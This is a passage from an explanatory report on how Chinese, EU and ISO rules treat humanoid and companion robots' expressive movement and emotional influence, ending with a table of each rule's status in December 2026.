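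*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that the measures target emotional manipulation, not human-like form itself. China regulates robots' bodies mainly through a separate 2026 system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, which the lawyers present as a response to physical risks such as collisions. They argue that a body doesn't necessarily increase emotional dependence and may even reduce it, because text and voice leave more to the imagination. But Xu and colleagues found that social cues raised trust more when the robot was physically present. A rule that covered a companion's words but not its gestures would therefore miss part of its influence.

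International safety standards treat movement as a physical hazard. Bector and colleagues note that ISO 10218-2:2025, a standard for industrial robots, sets limits on speed, distance from people and force of contact, but doesn't specify how a robot should communicate its intentions or confidence.

A working group called HRI4Humanoids wants to develop standards for how humanoid robots communicate with people. *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, its call for expert input, describes plans for common terms and technical specifications for gesture, posture, facial expression, gaze, pointing, touch, distance, timing and sound. The work is still at an early stage, and the group's survey begins by asking experts whether they agree with the existing ISO definition of a humanoid robot.

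| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it mention expressive movement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, gestures, facial expressions and body movement |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | In force | No |
| AI Act, Article 50(1), disclosure | In force | No, though the Commission's guidelines cover robots |
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force | No |
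| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Published | No, only physical limits on movement |
| HRI4Humanoids standards | In preparation | Yes, in detail |

Standards limited to humanoids would leave out robotic lamps, arms and dogs, which provided much of the evidence for these constraints. Shared terms from such standards could still help researchers test other robots. If a standard defined which movements count as gestures, two laboratories could remove the same movements to create a still version of a robot, then compare their results.
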